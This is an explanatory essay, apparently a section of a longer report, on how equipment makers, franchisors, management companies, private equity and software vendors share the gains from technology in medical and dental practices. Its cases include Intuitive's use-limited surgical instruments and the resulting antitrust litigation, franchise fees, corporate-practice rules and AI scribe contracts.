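### The surgical robot and its ten-use instruments

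Surgeons use a console to control Intuitive's da Vinci robot, whose arms hold small surgical instruments, called EndoWrists, inside the patient. Hospitals own or lease nearly all of these robots, so the hospital and the supplier are the main competitors for the gain. Surgeons have less at stake because Medicare pays them nothing for the hospital's equipment.

Each EndoWrist contains a counter, which Intuitive typically sets to ten. In *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Koh (2026) explains that the count drops by one each time the instrument is activated, however short or gentle the use, and that the instrument stops working at zero. Intuitive's contracts also require hospitals to fit the robot only with instruments that Intuitive has made or approved, and to get its consent before having them repaired.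 The hospital owns each instrument it buys, but the licence to use it expires when the uses run out.

In 2019 a family-run repair business, Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), began offering hospitals a way round the limit on uses. Its partner, Rebotix, had worked out how to reset the counter, and SIS charged 40% less than the price of a new instrument. If a new instrument costs $2,000 and allows ten uses, each use costs $200. Ten more uses from a $1,200 reset cost $120 each, which lowers the average over all twenty to $160.

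About six hospitals used SIS's service over six months. Intuitive then wrote to them that they were in breach of contract and that it might stop accepting their service calls for the robot. All of them stopped using SIS. A hospital needs repairs for a robot its surgeons have trained on more than it needs cheaper forceps.

Intuitive says the ten-use limit is for safety. Its *Brief of Appellee* (2025) explains that the cables and pulleys that move the instrument have to fit into a device only millimetres wide. According to the brief, early versions barely survived one or two uses, and engineers eventually got them to ten without loss of performance. It argues that ten uses made the robot more competitive, because many instruments for ordinary keyhole surgery can be used only once. It adds that Rebotix had failed to get FDA clearance for its modifications, that neither Rebotix nor SIS gave Intuitive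 the clinical proof it asked for, and that Intuitive had approved several other companies while SIS never applied.

Other evidence suggests that the limit on uses was not only about safety. According to Koh, Intuitive's marketing department chose the target number of uses, and the company tested safety only up to that number. Rebotix tested a sample of instruments through 29 uses and a smaller one through more than 50, and found no deterioration. Rebotix had an interest in that result, and six months at six hospitals is too short a record to settle the question. But a founding business plan shows that Intuitive wanted "recurring revenue rather than revenue from sale of capital equipment", to come from instruments that customers could reuse only as often as the company allowed. Safety could justify a limit of ten uses, but it would not by itself explain the price of a replacement or why only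 the seller should decide who may repair the instrument.

SIS sued in 2021. The central question was whether a buyer who knows about a restriction has accepted it. The Supreme Court considered this issue in 1992, in a case about repairs to Kodak photocopiers. Kodak argued that it could not overcharge for parts and service because customers would buy other copiers. The court did not accept that this was always true, because customers might be unable to work out a copier's lifetime cost or might find it too expensive to switch. Later courts turned this reasoning into a test that requires a plaintiff to show, among other things, that buyers did not generally know of the restriction when they chose the machine.

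The trial judge held SIS to that test, and SIS lost because it had no evidence on the point. On 13 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed, because the test is meant for markets in which buyers could have chosen another brand. Intuitive had more than 5,000 robots installed in the United States, while its rivals had a few dozen, and an expert for SIS put Intuitive's share of the market above 99%. Even a hospital that had read all the terms on instruments had no real alternative. The case now returns to the trial court, and no court has yet decided whether Intuitive broke the law. The appeals court did hold that a jury could reasonably find Intuitive's process for approving other suppliers illusory. The FTC, which had acted against the laser makers a generation earlier, had urged the court to revive the case, according to Law360's *Robo-Surgery Co., FTC Urge 9th Circ. To Revive Antitrust Case*.

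In October 2026, Intuitive also agreed to pay hospitals $450 million to settle a class action accusing it of monopolising the servicing of its robots. The agreement needs a judge's approval, according to Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit*. The settlement equals about two weeks of the company's revenue, which was $3.05 billion that quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026).

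### What Intuitive earns after the sale

Intuitive (2026) reported revenue of $10.1 billion for 2025, of which only about 16% came from selling robots. The other 84% was recurring: $6.0 billion from instruments and accessories, $1.6 billion from servicing, and nearly $0.9 billion from operating leases, under which the company keeps ownership of the robot.

Intuitive counted more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, and its revenue from instruments and accessories came to roughly $1,900 per procedure. The true figure is a little lower, because that revenue includes supplies for a second product, a robot for examining the lungs. Hospitals still pay several times as much per operation as eye surgeons paid Visx at its peak, though for much more complex surgery.

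It is harder to say how much of this is economic rent. Intuitive's operating profit was $2.9 billion, or 29% of revenue, after spending $1.3 billion on research and development. Some of that profit is a return on the billions the company invested before the robot covered its costs, and some probably reflects the lack of a rival. The accounts alone cannot separate the two.

Usage-based leases apply the same approach to the robot itself. Revenue from them grew by 57% in 2025, when they accounted for 61% of Intuitive's operating lease revenue, up from 43% in 2023. Figures from Intuitive and its *Form 8-K* (2026) show a steadier pattern in how hospitals acquire robots than this growth might suggest.

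| Quarter | Robots placed | On operating leases | On usage-based leases | Usage-based share of all placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 493 | 222 | 140 | 28% |
| First quarter 2025 | 367 | 198 | 107 | 29% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 532 | 250 | 150 | 28% |
| First quarter 2026 | 431 | 243 | 118 | 27% |

Hospitals choose a usage-based lease for a little over a quarter of new robots, about the same share as a year earlier. Revenue from these leases grows mainly because robots leased in earlier years stay in use as new ones are added, and because surgeons are doing more operations. A hospital that is unsure how many patients it will have can reasonably prefer this arrangement, though it pays separately for instruments.

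A hospital that buys its robot still pays by use, because the counter works the same way as on a leased one. Only competition among robot makers would change that. If several companies sold robots of similar quality, a hospital could compare the total cost of each machine and ten years of its instruments and choose the cheapest, as eye surgeons could once Nidek entered the market.

### Doctors who lease machines to hospitals

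Surgeons could in principle earn a return on hospital equipment by buying a machine together and leasing it to the hospital. If the hospital paid them for each use, their income would rise with every operation. Urologists set up companies to lease out surgical lasers in this way.

United States law has closed most of that route. The federal physician self-referral law, usually called the Stark law, bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for hospital care to an organisation with which they have a financial tie, unless an exception applies. One exception covers equipment leased at a market rent that does not vary with the doctor's referrals. For years, Medicare's administrators accepted a fixed rent per use. A rule that took effect in October 2009 ended this for patients whom the machine's owner had referred to the hospital. It also banned rent set as a percentage of the machine's revenue.

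An association of urologists' leasing ventures sued. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the law allowed the agency to ban such rents, but that the agency had unreasonably interpreted a 1993 congressional report that seemed to approve of them. The court sent the rule back for a better explanation. The agency reissued the same ban in late 2016, this time relying on its power to add conditions that protect Medicare from abuse.

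Suppose a group of urologists rents a laser to a hospital for $1,000 per use, and the hospital uses it 200 times a year, always on the group's own patients, so the group collects $200,000. Under the rule, the group may still charge a fixed $200,000 a year if that is the market rent, but if the number of operations rises to 300, the hospital gets the benefit and the group earns nothing more. The rule is meant to keep doctors from choosing laser surgery because they profit from the laser. It also prevents them from using leases that let a supplier share in growing use, which Intuitive can use because it refers no patients.

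### Milling crowns in the dental office

A dentist who owns a milling machine can use it to make crowns for the practice's own patients instead of paying a laboratory. To make a crown the usual way, the dentist shapes the damaged tooth, takes an impression, fits a temporary crown and sends the impression to a laboratory. The patient returns a week or more later for the permanent crown. With a machine in the office, the dentist scans the tooth, designs the crown on a screen and mills it from a ceramic block while the patient waits. The practice saves the laboratory's fee and the second visit, but it pays for the machine, the blocks and the staff time spent on design and finishing.

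Whether this is worth it depends on how many crowns the practice makes:

**break-even crowns per month = monthly cost of the machine ÷ saving per crown**

In a hypothetical example, a scanner and mill cost a dental practice $2,500 a month, including loan payments, software and repairs. A laboratory charges $150 per crown, while making one in the office costs $50 in materials and extra staff time. The practice therefore saves $100 per crown and must make 25 a month to break even. If the dentist can fill each freed second appointment with treatment that brings in $150 after supplies, the gain is $250 per crown and the practice needs only ten.

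| Crowns per month | Monthly result if the freed appointments stay empty | Monthly result if the dentist fills them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | –$1,500 | $0 |
| 15 | –$1,000 | $1,250 |
| 25 | $0 | $3,750 |
| 31 | $600 | $5,250 |

The smaller practices described earlier had laboratory bills averaging about $4,630 a month, which gives a rough idea of where a typical dentist falls in this table. At $150 each, that would buy 31 crowns a month, but some of the bill pays for dentures and other work that a small office mill does not replace. If half the bill is for crowns that the dentist could mill, the practice makes about 15 a month and loses money on the machine unless it fills the freed appointments. Most of the gain for an average practice therefore comes from freeing the dentist's time. Sales estimates are worth checking on this point because they may count every freed appointment as income and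 leave out the time that the dentist or an assistant spends at the mill.

A dentist with more patients than appointments can expect the full $250, but one with unfilled appointments may earn only the $100.

Many dentists have decided that the technology is worth having. Downey, Bennani and Veerasamy (2026), in *Key Factors Influencing the Adoption of CAD/CAM*, surveyed dentists in New Zealand about computer-aided design and manufacture. Of those who replied, 59% used it for crowns and similar restorations. About two-thirds of users had a chairside system, which makes the restoration in the office, so nearly 40% of respondents probably had one. But only 19% of the dentists approached took part, and those who had bought the equipment may have been keener to reply. If none of the others used the technology, the share of users among all the dentists approached would be under 12%. New Zealand's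 fees and insurance also differ from those in the United States.

The dentists named cost and lack of training as the main barriers, and efficiency and keeping up with technology as the main attractions. These are self-reported reasons, not measurements of profit. Downey and colleagues also found that adoption was associated with how many restorations a dentist makes, as expected if the break-even point matters.

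The milling machine is a better asset for its owner than the laser or the robot because dentists can offer crowns without one, by ordering them from a laboratory. If a maker charged more than it is worth to a dentist to avoid the laboratory fee and the second visit, it would have few customers. The owner's advantage also depends on being able to buy ceramic blocks from several makers. If a mill accepted only its own maker's blocks, the maker could raise their price after the sale, much as Intuitive can with instruments.

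The option of using a laboratory also limits the dentist's gain. In the New Zealand survey, 87% of the 40 dental technicians who replied used computer-aided manufacture, compared with 59% of the dentists. Laboratories that automate can charge less. If the laboratory's price in the example fell from $150 to $110, the saving per crown would drop from $100 to $60. A dentist who could not fill the freed appointments would then need 42 crowns a month instead of 25 to break even, because the monthly payments on the machine would not change. A dentist who kept using the laboratory would get the lower price without buying a machine.

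## Franchises, management companies and private equity

Franchisors and management companies take part of a practice's income no matter who owns the equipment, so joining one pays off only if its help brings in more than it costs. Their charges are fairly easy to find out, but few researchers have measured what practitioners earn after they join. Owners who sell a practice shortly before they retire probably do best.

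### What an optometry franchise takes

Pearle Vision is an American chain of eye care centres, where optometrists test patients' sight and the shop sells glasses and contact lenses. Most centres belong to franchisees, who pay to run them under the chain's name and rules. Pearle Vision charges $30,000 to join, a royalty of 7% of sales and a further 8% for advertising. In return, franchisees get the brand, help with finding and fitting out a site, training, national advertising and the chain's discounts from suppliers.

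Opening a new centre costs about $680,000 to $1.27 million, according to Luxottica's *Franchise Disclosure Document* (2024), the summary of terms that the franchisor must give buyers before they sign. The contract usually lasts five to ten years.

The fees apply to sales of glasses and lenses but not to eye exams. Pearle Vision published 2025 results for 169 centres that belong to an optometrist or an ophthalmologist (an eye doctor). These centres paid an average of $150,000 in fees, about 10% of their revenue but 40% of their profit before the fees. Profit here means what remains after the owner's salary but before interest, tax and depreciation. The table groups the centres by revenue.

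| | All centres | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,437,000 | $2,566,000 | $1,533,000 | $1,041,000 | $618,000 |
| Royalty and advertising fees | $150,000 | $260,000 | $165,000 | $112,000 | $65,000 |
| Profit after the fees | $223,000 | $446,000 | $272,000 | $140,000 | $36,000 |
| Fees as a share of profit before the fees | 40% | 37% | 38% | 44% | 64% |

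Every centre pays the same percentage of its sales in fees, so the fees take the largest share of profit from centres with the thinnest margins. The figures come from franchisees' unaudited accounts and exclude centres that were less than a year old or reported late.

A franchise pays for itself if the brand brings in enough extra customers. Each dollar of glasses and lenses costs these centres about 40 cents to supply, which leaves 60 cents, or 45 cents after franchise fees. A centre that would sell $788,000 of glasses and lenses without the brand must sell about $1,051,000 with it, a third more, to make the same profit. If the owner would otherwise have spent 8% of sales on advertising, the brand needs to raise sales by only about 16%. Both figures hold only if the extra customers require no extra staff.

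Discounts on stock could also cover the royalties. In a 2008 trade article (Morgan, *Franchising*), a franchisee of another chain, Sterling Optical, says that discounts return everything the practice pays in royalties. For Pearle Vision's average centre, discounts of about 15% on stock would cover the 7% royalty. But Pearle Vision's franchisor belongs to EssilorLuxottica, which makes lenses and frames. Luxottica warns franchise buyers that they may have to buy from the franchisor or its chosen suppliers at higher prices than they could find themselves. The group can therefore earn both a royalty on the glasses and a profit on the lenses and frames.

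No published figures show what the same optometrists would earn on their own. The number of franchised Pearle Vision centres fell from 452 to 424 between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, so not every optometrist accepts the offer. Over the same years, the number at Vision Source, another optometry franchise with the same parent company, rose slightly from 2,992 to 3,027, according to its *Franchise Disclosure Document* (2026).

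A franchisee who pays royalties on sales keeps all the savings from a tool that only cuts costs. If software saves a centre $20,000 in wages, the owner keeps the full amount, less the price of the software. If the software instead raises sales of glasses by $20,000, the owner gains $12,000 after paying for the stock, and the fees take $3,000 of that. Software that speeds up eye exams does not add to the owner's royalties. However, the franchisor can change its operating rules without the franchisee's consent, and the franchisee must pay for any new equipment the rules require.

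Optometrists can also own the company that organises them. Texas State Optical was an ordinary franchise until 2001, when its optometrists bought out the franchisor. One of them, Kevin Katz, told Morgan that some earlier owners had overpaid for the company and squeezed the franchisees to get their money back. After the buyout, the members stopped paying royalties, and each held a refundable $4,000 share. The central office cost about $1 million a year, funded mostly by suppliers' rebates. That was about 1.5% of the more than $66 million in sales that the practices together expected in 2007, though the office probably did less for its members than a franchisor would.

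### Why McDonald's left money to its franchisees

Kaufmann and Lafontaine (1994), in *Costs of Control*, used financial data to show that McDonald's left its franchisees with economic rent, meaning that they earned more than they could have elsewhere. A franchisor might be expected to raise its fees until no such rent remained. After the costs of acquiring and running the restaurant, a new franchisee could expect future profits worth between $300,000 and $455,000 at signing, in 1982 dollars.

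Kaufmann and Lafontaine give two reasons why McDonald's left money with its franchisees. Franchisees share in the profit, and the risk of losing a valuable restaurant gives them another strong incentive to run it well. McDonald's could have recovered the money in advance by charging a higher entry fee, but the people it wanted as franchisees could not afford one.

Clinics have some of the same need for good incentives. A chain cannot easily check whether a dentist's diagnosis was right, so it has a reason to make the job worth keeping. But a dentist already has a licence and a reputation to lose, and practice software can track appointments and treatments more closely than an inspector could. Both reduce what the chain must pay for careful work.

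The wealth argument applies less well to management companies. Many young dentists have too much student debt to pay a large entry fee, but these companies usually pay an owner a lump sum at the start and collect part of the practice's income later, so the practitioner does not need to be rich.

Dentists can also leave and open a practice down the road, whereas a McDonald's franchisee who leaves cannot sell Big Macs. A company that organises dentists therefore has to let them keep roughly what they could earn alone, unless a contract stops them from competing.

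Pearle Vision's results suggest that its average franchisee does well but many do not. The average profit of $223,000 is 23% of the $974,000 midpoint cost of opening a centre. The bottom quarter's $36,000 is less than 4% of that cost, before interest and the replacement of worn-out equipment. Some of these owners will have paid less to join, for example by converting a practice they already had.

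### How a manager controls a practice it cannot own

Many American states have corporate practice of medicine rules, which bar people or companies without a licence from owning practices or directing care. Most of these states focus on doctors, but New York's rules cover nearly every licensed profession, including nursing and clinical social work, according to *The Corporate Practice Prohibition in New York* (2015), a commentary by the law firm Mintz.

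Investors can still build a chain by separating the clinical business from the rest of the practice. In a typical arrangement, a dentist owns a professional company that employs the other dentists. A management company leases the premises and equipment to the professional company, employs the office staff, handles the billing, licenses the brand and charges a fee under a long contract. The contract may also let the manager choose who takes over the practice if the owner leaves. The dentist is the legal owner but would have no premises, equipment or brand without the manager. Under the property-rights theory described earlier, this dependence gives the manager most of the bargaining power.

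In 2015, New York's attorney general settled with Aspen Dental Management, which served seven practices with 40 offices in the state. According to the attorney general's *NY AG Announces Settlement With Aspen Dental Management*, the company ran nearly all of the practices' money through a single bank account that their owners could not use. It took a set percentage of each office's monthly gross profit, which New York law prohibits. Its non-compete agreements barred the practices from competing with any other Aspen practice, wherever it was. Staff were under pressure to sell more treatment.

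The company paid a $450,000 penalty and agreed to give the practices control of their own money. Its chief executive, Robert Fontana, accused the attorney general of mischaracterising the business, and the company said it had never made decisions about patients' care (Heath, 2015, *Dental Chain Violated New York Law, Settlement Says*).

California made similar allegations against the company 11 years later. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026), Aspen Dental chose, bought and furnished its 19 offices in the state, including the artwork in the bathrooms, and offered hygienists $50 to $100 for each sale of clear aligners. The company agreed to pay $2 million in penalties under a settlement announced in May 2026, which still needed a court's approval at the time. It also agreed not to own any practice's premises,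 replace an owner with a dentist of its choosing or make owners give up their practice if they end the contract.

The company also agreed not to base its fees on revenue, sales or profits. Under a fixed fee, the dentist in the earlier crown example would keep the $30 per crown that went to the manager, at least until the manager raised the fee.

Rules about who may employ a professional can also change who gets the income. Pearle Vision's franchisees do not have to be optometrists. In 64 centres, the franchisee is an optician or investor who sublets space to an optometrist. The optometrist keeps the exam fees, and the franchisee's profit averaged $120,000 in 2025. In 131 centres where the franchisee employs the optometrist, profit averaged $219,000 on almost the same sales of glasses. These franchisees collected an average of $306,000 in exam fees, most of which went on wages and other costs.

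### The boom and collapse of the 1990s

Publicly traded companies first tried to manage doctors' practices on a large scale in the 1990s. *Capital Markets and Medical Care* (2024), a history of these companies, describes contracts that typically lasted 20 to 40 years. The manager kept the accounts, negotiated with insurers and lent money for equipment, in exchange for 15% to 20% of a group's operating income and part of its earnings from extra services. At 20%, the group's operating income had to rise by a quarter before the doctors broke even. Some companies instead bought practices, generally for $250,000 to $500,000 per doctor.

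Companies that bought and managed doctors' practices could grow without making the practices more profitable. PhyCor, founded in 1988, could borrow $1 million against every $300,000 of doctors' cash flow that it bought, and spend the loan on more practices. Each purchase added to its revenue and helped its share price, which made it easier to borrow again.

By 1998 there were about 120 such companies, 40 of them on the stock market. The crash began after PhyCor announced in October 1997 that it would buy MedPartners, a much larger rival, for $7 billion in shares. MedPartners reported a $647 million charge for restructuring and lost value, and the two companies called off the deal three months later. Shareholders in the industry lost $9 billion in 1998, and many sued, alleging that the companies had inflated their earnings.

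Doctors lost too, as the collapse bankrupted groups that had taken on debt and broke up others that had worked together for years. Lowes, in *PPMs*, describes an 80-doctor practice in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, that disbanded as late as 2000. Falling share prices and the loss of credit would have ruined even useful management companies, so the collapse does not prove that these companies ran practices badly. But when investors were buying the shares, nobody had measured whether the companies lowered costs or improved care.

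Debt is also a problem for some of today's chains. According to DentistryIQ's *Is dentistry really 35% consolidated?*, several of the largest dental support organizations (DSOs), which manage practices' non-clinical work, reached restructuring agreements with their creditors in the first half of 2026. One of them, Affordable Care, shed about $975 million of its $1.4 billion debt, and its lenders took control.

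### How many practitioners still own their practices

Most dentists still own their practices, but most doctors do not. The figures depend on what counts as affiliation with an outside company. According to ADA News' *HPI*, the American Dental Association counts a practice as affiliated with a dental support organisation (DSO) if an outside company manages any of its non-clinical work, such as billing or marketing. Private equity affiliation is narrower and requires a fund to have bought into the practice or the group it belongs to. These funds often buy companies with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years.

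The ownership figures for dentists below come from ADA News' *HPI Shifting practice patterns* and Dental Economics' *How does private equity ownership really affect dental practices?*. *What would John Maynard Keynes say about contemporary oral health?* provides the DSO figures, and ADA News' *Private equity affiliation among dentists increases* provides those for private equity. The figures for doctors come from a survey the American Medical Association (AMA) runs every two years, and appear in AuntMinnie's *Physicians slide away from practice ownership* and the AMA's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* and *Physician Practice Benchmark Survey*.

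| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Dentists** | | |
| Own their practice | 85% (2005) | 76% (2019), 73% (2023) |
| Affiliated with a DSO | 7.4% (2015) | 16.1% (2024) |
| Affiliated with private equity | 6.6% (2015) | 12.8% (2021) |
| **Doctors** | | |
| Own a share of their practice | 53.2% (2012) | 35.4% (2024) |
| Work in private practice | 60.1% (2012) | 42.2% (2024) |
| Work in a hospital-owned practice | 23.4% (2012) | 34.5% (2024) |
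| Work in a practice owned by private equity | 4.5% (2022) | 6.5% (2024) |

Those two rows differ because a doctor can work in a private practice without owning a share of it. Hospitals organise far more doctors than private equity does. In the AMA's *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups*, 71% of doctors who had sold their practices in the previous ten years cited inadequate payment rates as a reason, and 65% cited the need for access to costly resources. Expensive equipment and software can therefore push owners to sell, though they can also raise owners' income.

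Dentists in their first ten years of practice are the most likely to work with a dental support organisation, and 26.5% of them did in 2024. Dentists also become owners later than they used to. Only 21% of those who graduated between 2016 and 2020 owned a practice three to seven years later, compared with at least 63% of those who graduated in 2010 or earlier at a similar stage.

The ADA's economists conclude that younger dentists are delaying ownership, not giving it up. According to another article in ADA News' *HPI*, 81% of dentists who graduated between 2006 and 2010 were owners 15 to 19 years later, compared with 89% of those who graduated in the early 1990s. But the 2006–10 graduates also became owners early, so their ownership rate is weak evidence about dentists who start later. The 2011–15 graduates are better evidence. Their ownership rate rose from 33% early in their careers to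 58% after 10 to 14 years, still 14 points behind the group before them. It will take several more years to see whether they catch up.

### What happens to doctors after a private equity purchase

A private equity fund usually pays a practice's owners a lump sum in exchange for part of their future income. The Commonwealth Fund's *Is Private Equity a Friend or Foe to Physicians?*, which draws on interviews with six doctors and four advisers, reports that the manager then takes 20% to 30% of the practice's profits, known as "the scrape". The fund typically promises "income repair", the industry's term for restoring the doctors' pay by raising revenue or cutting costs.

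Suppose a doctor who earns $500,000 a year gives up 30% of that income, or $150,000 a year, for a lump sum of six times that amount, $900,000. If the doctor's income never recovers, they will be $150,000 better off if they retire after five years and $2.1 million worse off if they work for another 20, before counting tax and any return on the lump sum.

Berquist, Klarnet and Dafny (2025), in *Sale of Private Equity–Owned Physician Practices and Physician Turnover*, cite reports that private equity funds pay between 3 and 13 times a practice's earnings.

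The doctors the Commonwealth Fund interviewed had very different results. Raj Patel, a urologist near Chicago, recovered his old income within a year after his practice joined Solaris Health, partly by enrolling patients in clinical trials. Adrienne Towsen, an orthopaedic surgeon in Pennsylvania, said her group lost income from scans and physical therapy worth up to $100,000 a year to each doctor. She would have had to repay her lump sum if she had left within three years. Orthopaedic surgeon Jason Sansone and his partners kept their practice's equity but hired the same management company that worked with Towsen's group.

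These stories suggest that an organiser helps most when a practice has room to grow. A manager can improve little for a surgeon who already works full days and owns a scanner. But six people are too few to show how often doctors recover their income.

The closest large study of pay, *Physician Compensation In Physician-Owned And Hospital-Owned Practices* (2021), covers hospital ownership. It combined national surveys of ownership and income from 2014 to 2018. Doctors in practices that hospitals bought earned an average of 0.8%, or $2,987 a year, less than those who stayed independent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians in hospital-owned practices often earn less than those who are independent*. Non-surgical specialists earned 2.4% less. A small drop in pay does not mean that employed doctors are worse off, because the hospitals may have paid for the practices separately and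 the doctors may value being free of the paperwork.

Researchers know more about staffing. Singh, Bejarano Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Turnover Increased In Private Equity–Acquired Physician Practices*, compared 200 eye practices bought by private equity with 403 similar practices that were not. Over three years, the purchased practices gained 2.7 more clinicians than the others, an increase of 47%. The share of doctors leaving each year, initially about 5%, also rose by 13 percentage points more than at the others. The data do not show why they left, and some may have moved to another office of the same company.

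Doctors also leave after a private equity fund sells their practice. Berquist and colleagues matched 405 doctors whose practices had been sold this way with 810 doctors in the same specialty and area whose practices were of similar size. Two years after the sale, the doctors in the sold practices were 16.5 percentage points more likely to be working elsewhere and 10 points more likely to have moved to a practice with more than 120 clinicians. Many of those large practices probably belong to hospitals or companies, so few of the doctors who left are likely to have become owners again.

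An organiser can cover its own cost by raising prices, at the expense of patients and insurers. An OECD review describes a Finnish study in which prices for doctors' appointments and dental care rose by about 10% after chains bought clinics, apparently because the chains applied their own price lists. It also cites an American study that found higher prices in eight of ten medical specialties after private equity purchases.

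Private equity purchases of American dental practices between 2015 and 2021 raised the practices' list prices by about 3.3% but did not raise the rates that insurers agreed to pay, according to Decisions in Dentistry. The purchased practices also shifted from check-ups and prevention towards fillings, surgery and other treatments that usually pay more.

Organisers can also increase the amount of care provided. Singh, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices*, compared 578 skin, eye and digestive practices bought by private equity with 2,874 independent ones and found that spending, new patients and visits all grew more in the purchased practices. Brown University's *Private equity acquisition can expand primary care use by expanding workforce* (2026) reports similar growth in care at 225 primary care practices, which hired more staff.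 More patients bring in more revenue, but the doctors receive only what is left after the new clinicians are paid and the manager takes its share.

### Buying practices in order to automate them

Some investors now buy professional firms because they expect AI to make them cheaper to run. Venture capital firms, including General Catalyst and Thrive Capital, have backed companies that buy service businesses, such as accounting firms and IT support companies, and automate part of their work. The previous owners' share of the gain depends on what they knew when they agreed a price.

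Suppose a dental practice makes $160,000 a year after paying its dentist a normal salary, and practices like it sell for six times profit, or $960,000. Software that costs $14,000 a year could halve its $108,000 bill for office staff. Profit would rise by $40,000 a year, and the practice would be worth $240,000 more. If only one buyer sees this, that buyer gets the whole increase. If several do, they will bid the price up towards $1.2 million, and the seller will get most of the increase. A dentist who intends to stay independent could buy the same software and keep the $40,000 a year, provided the vendor does not charge small practices much more than chains.

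Corporate practice rules make this strategy harder in medicine and dentistry than in IT support. An investor who cannot own the practice has to collect the savings through the management fee, and under terms like those in Aspen's California settlement, the fee cannot rise automatically with profit. Large chains can still raise a fixed fee when they renew the contract or charge separately for the software.

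Two states tightened their rules in 2025. Oregon's Senate Bill 951 restricts management companies from owning or controlling a majority of the medical practices they manage, and limits the non-compete agreements that can keep doctors from leaving. California gave its attorney general more power to act against companies that interfere with medical and dental practices, including their coding and billing, according to Becker's Dental's *How private equity could influence dentistry in 2026*. Billing is one of the easiest parts of a practice to automate, and a management company that installs billing software may have to show that the dentist or doctor still decides what the practice charges for.

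## Software subscriptions: patient records, dental software and AI scribes

Practices pay for most of their software by subscription, and competition keeps some of it cheap. Dozens of companies now sell AI scribes, and a doctor can get one for less than $100 a month, or free. A record system is much harder to replace, because everything else in the practice depends on it. Scribes are most useful when they write directly into the record, so companies that sell record systems are well placed to take over the scribe market.

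### Four ways to charge

Most scribe companies charge a flat fee per clinician. Commure, for example, charges small practices $59 a month if they pay for a year, or $89 month by month, according to its *Best AI Medical Scribes 2026* (2026). The practice keeps whatever the tool brings in above the fee, however many patients it sees.

athenahealth, which sells record and billing software to doctors' offices, has traditionally taken a percentage of what a practice collects. At an invented rate of 5%, a practice that collects $1 million pays $50,000 a year. The company does much of the billing work in return, and it earns nothing from a claim that nobody pays, so it has a reason to pursue unpaid ones. But it also collects 5% of the revenue from a new doctor or from a tool that the practice bought elsewhere. Like a franchise royalty, the percentage leaves the practice all the savings from a tool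 that only cuts costs.

Other companies charge per case. Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign, plans each patient's tooth straightening in software and then makes a series of clear plastic trays, called aligners. The dentist pays for each patient treated and owes nothing in a month without cases.

OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, is free to verified American clinicians and makes its money from advertisers, mostly drug companies. The practice keeps the whole gain, but if the advertisements lead doctors to prescribe more expensive drugs, insurers and patients pay for the tool through their drug bills.

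### Clear aligners after the patents expired

Align's first important patents expired in October 2017, and several large dental suppliers now sell competing aligners to dentists. Align's aligner revenue was about $1.3 billion on roughly 930,000 cases in 2017, or $1,400 per case, and about $3.2 billion on 2.5 million cases in 2024, or $1,300 per case. Adjusted for inflation of about 28%, revenue per case fell by roughly a quarter. Align's operating profit fell from about 24% of revenue to 15%. Competition reduced the supplier's share, but much more slowly than it cut the laser fee, which fell by 60% in a day.

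Dentists' fees are harder to track, because they vary by town and by how much the teeth need to be moved. American patients commonly paid $3,000 to $8,000 for a full course of treatment both before the patents expired and in the mid-2020s. On a $5,000 fee, the dentist would have kept $3,600 after paying Align in 2017 and $3,700 in 2024, before staff, rent and the dentist's own time. After inflation, that is a fall too, and patients probably got most of the benefit.

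SmileDirectClub tried to take the dentist's share by selling aligners directly to patients for about $2,000, without regular visits to a dentist. It went bankrupt in 2023 and closed that December. The company also had heavy debts and marketing costs, so its failure does not prove that patients need to see a dentist in person, but no competitor at that price has displaced the dentist.

Align's software proposes the treatment plan and the dentist reviews it, so general dentists can take on simpler cases that they once referred to orthodontists. General dentists gain a new source of income, and orthodontists face more competition, much as Autor's account of expertise predicts.

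### Why leaving is expensive

A practice that changes its record system has to move years of notes, images, appointments and unpaid bills. Since the end of 2023, federal rules have required certified medical record systems to let a practice export its patients' data. Even so, the new system may not be able to read every field, and staff work slowly for weeks while they learn the unfamiliar program. Many dental programs are outside the certification scheme.

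Each additional program connected to the patient record makes it harder to switch record vendors. Brendan Keeler, a specialist in connecting health software, says record vendors are fighting to own the AI scribe so that a patient's data stays on their platform from the first consultation to the bill (Sacra's *Brendan Keeler, interoperability lead at HTD Health*). Scribes from other companies depend on the record vendor for access to the record.

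Contract terms can add to the dependence. *Take note* (2026), in the doctors' trade magazine Medical Economics, advises practices to specify how a vendor may use patients' health information and to forbid it from re-identifying people in anonymised data. Under American privacy law, a vendor may anonymise patients' data and use it, including to train its models, if its contract with the practice permits this. If it does, the doctor's corrections to thousands of draft notes improve a product that the vendor sells to the doctor's competitors. This is the transfer of know-how in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, with the software company in place of headquarters.

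AI scribe vendors differ widely in how long they keep visit recordings and transcripts. According to Commure, Freed deletes audio within about a minute of writing the note, Suki keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, and Abridge sets the period in each customer's contract. A hospital group can negotiate these terms, but a small practice that signs a standard contract has little chance to.

The vendor can also change the product after the sale. Afshar and Baumann (2026) tested an AI scribe at the University of Wisconsin's health system in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. They set up their own monitoring because they could not control updates and got no notice of them.

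The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare showed how costly it can be to depend on one supplier. Change, which belongs to the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between practices and insurers across much of the United States. It took its systems offline on 21 February after the attack, and many practices could no longer bill. Moving to another clearing house took weeks, partly because practices had to enrol again with each insurer. In a survey by the American Medical Association that spring, about 80% of the practices that replied had lost revenue from unpaid claims, and 55% had used their owners' or doctors' personal funds to cover expenses. The practices hit hardest may have been more likely to reply. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion, so many practices came to owe money to Change's owner.

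A subscription fee does not include this kind of cost. A practice with monthly expenses of $80,000 that loses six weeks of income needs $120,000 in cash or credit, which could easily be more than it has paid for billing software in a decade.

### What AI scribes do for doctors' time

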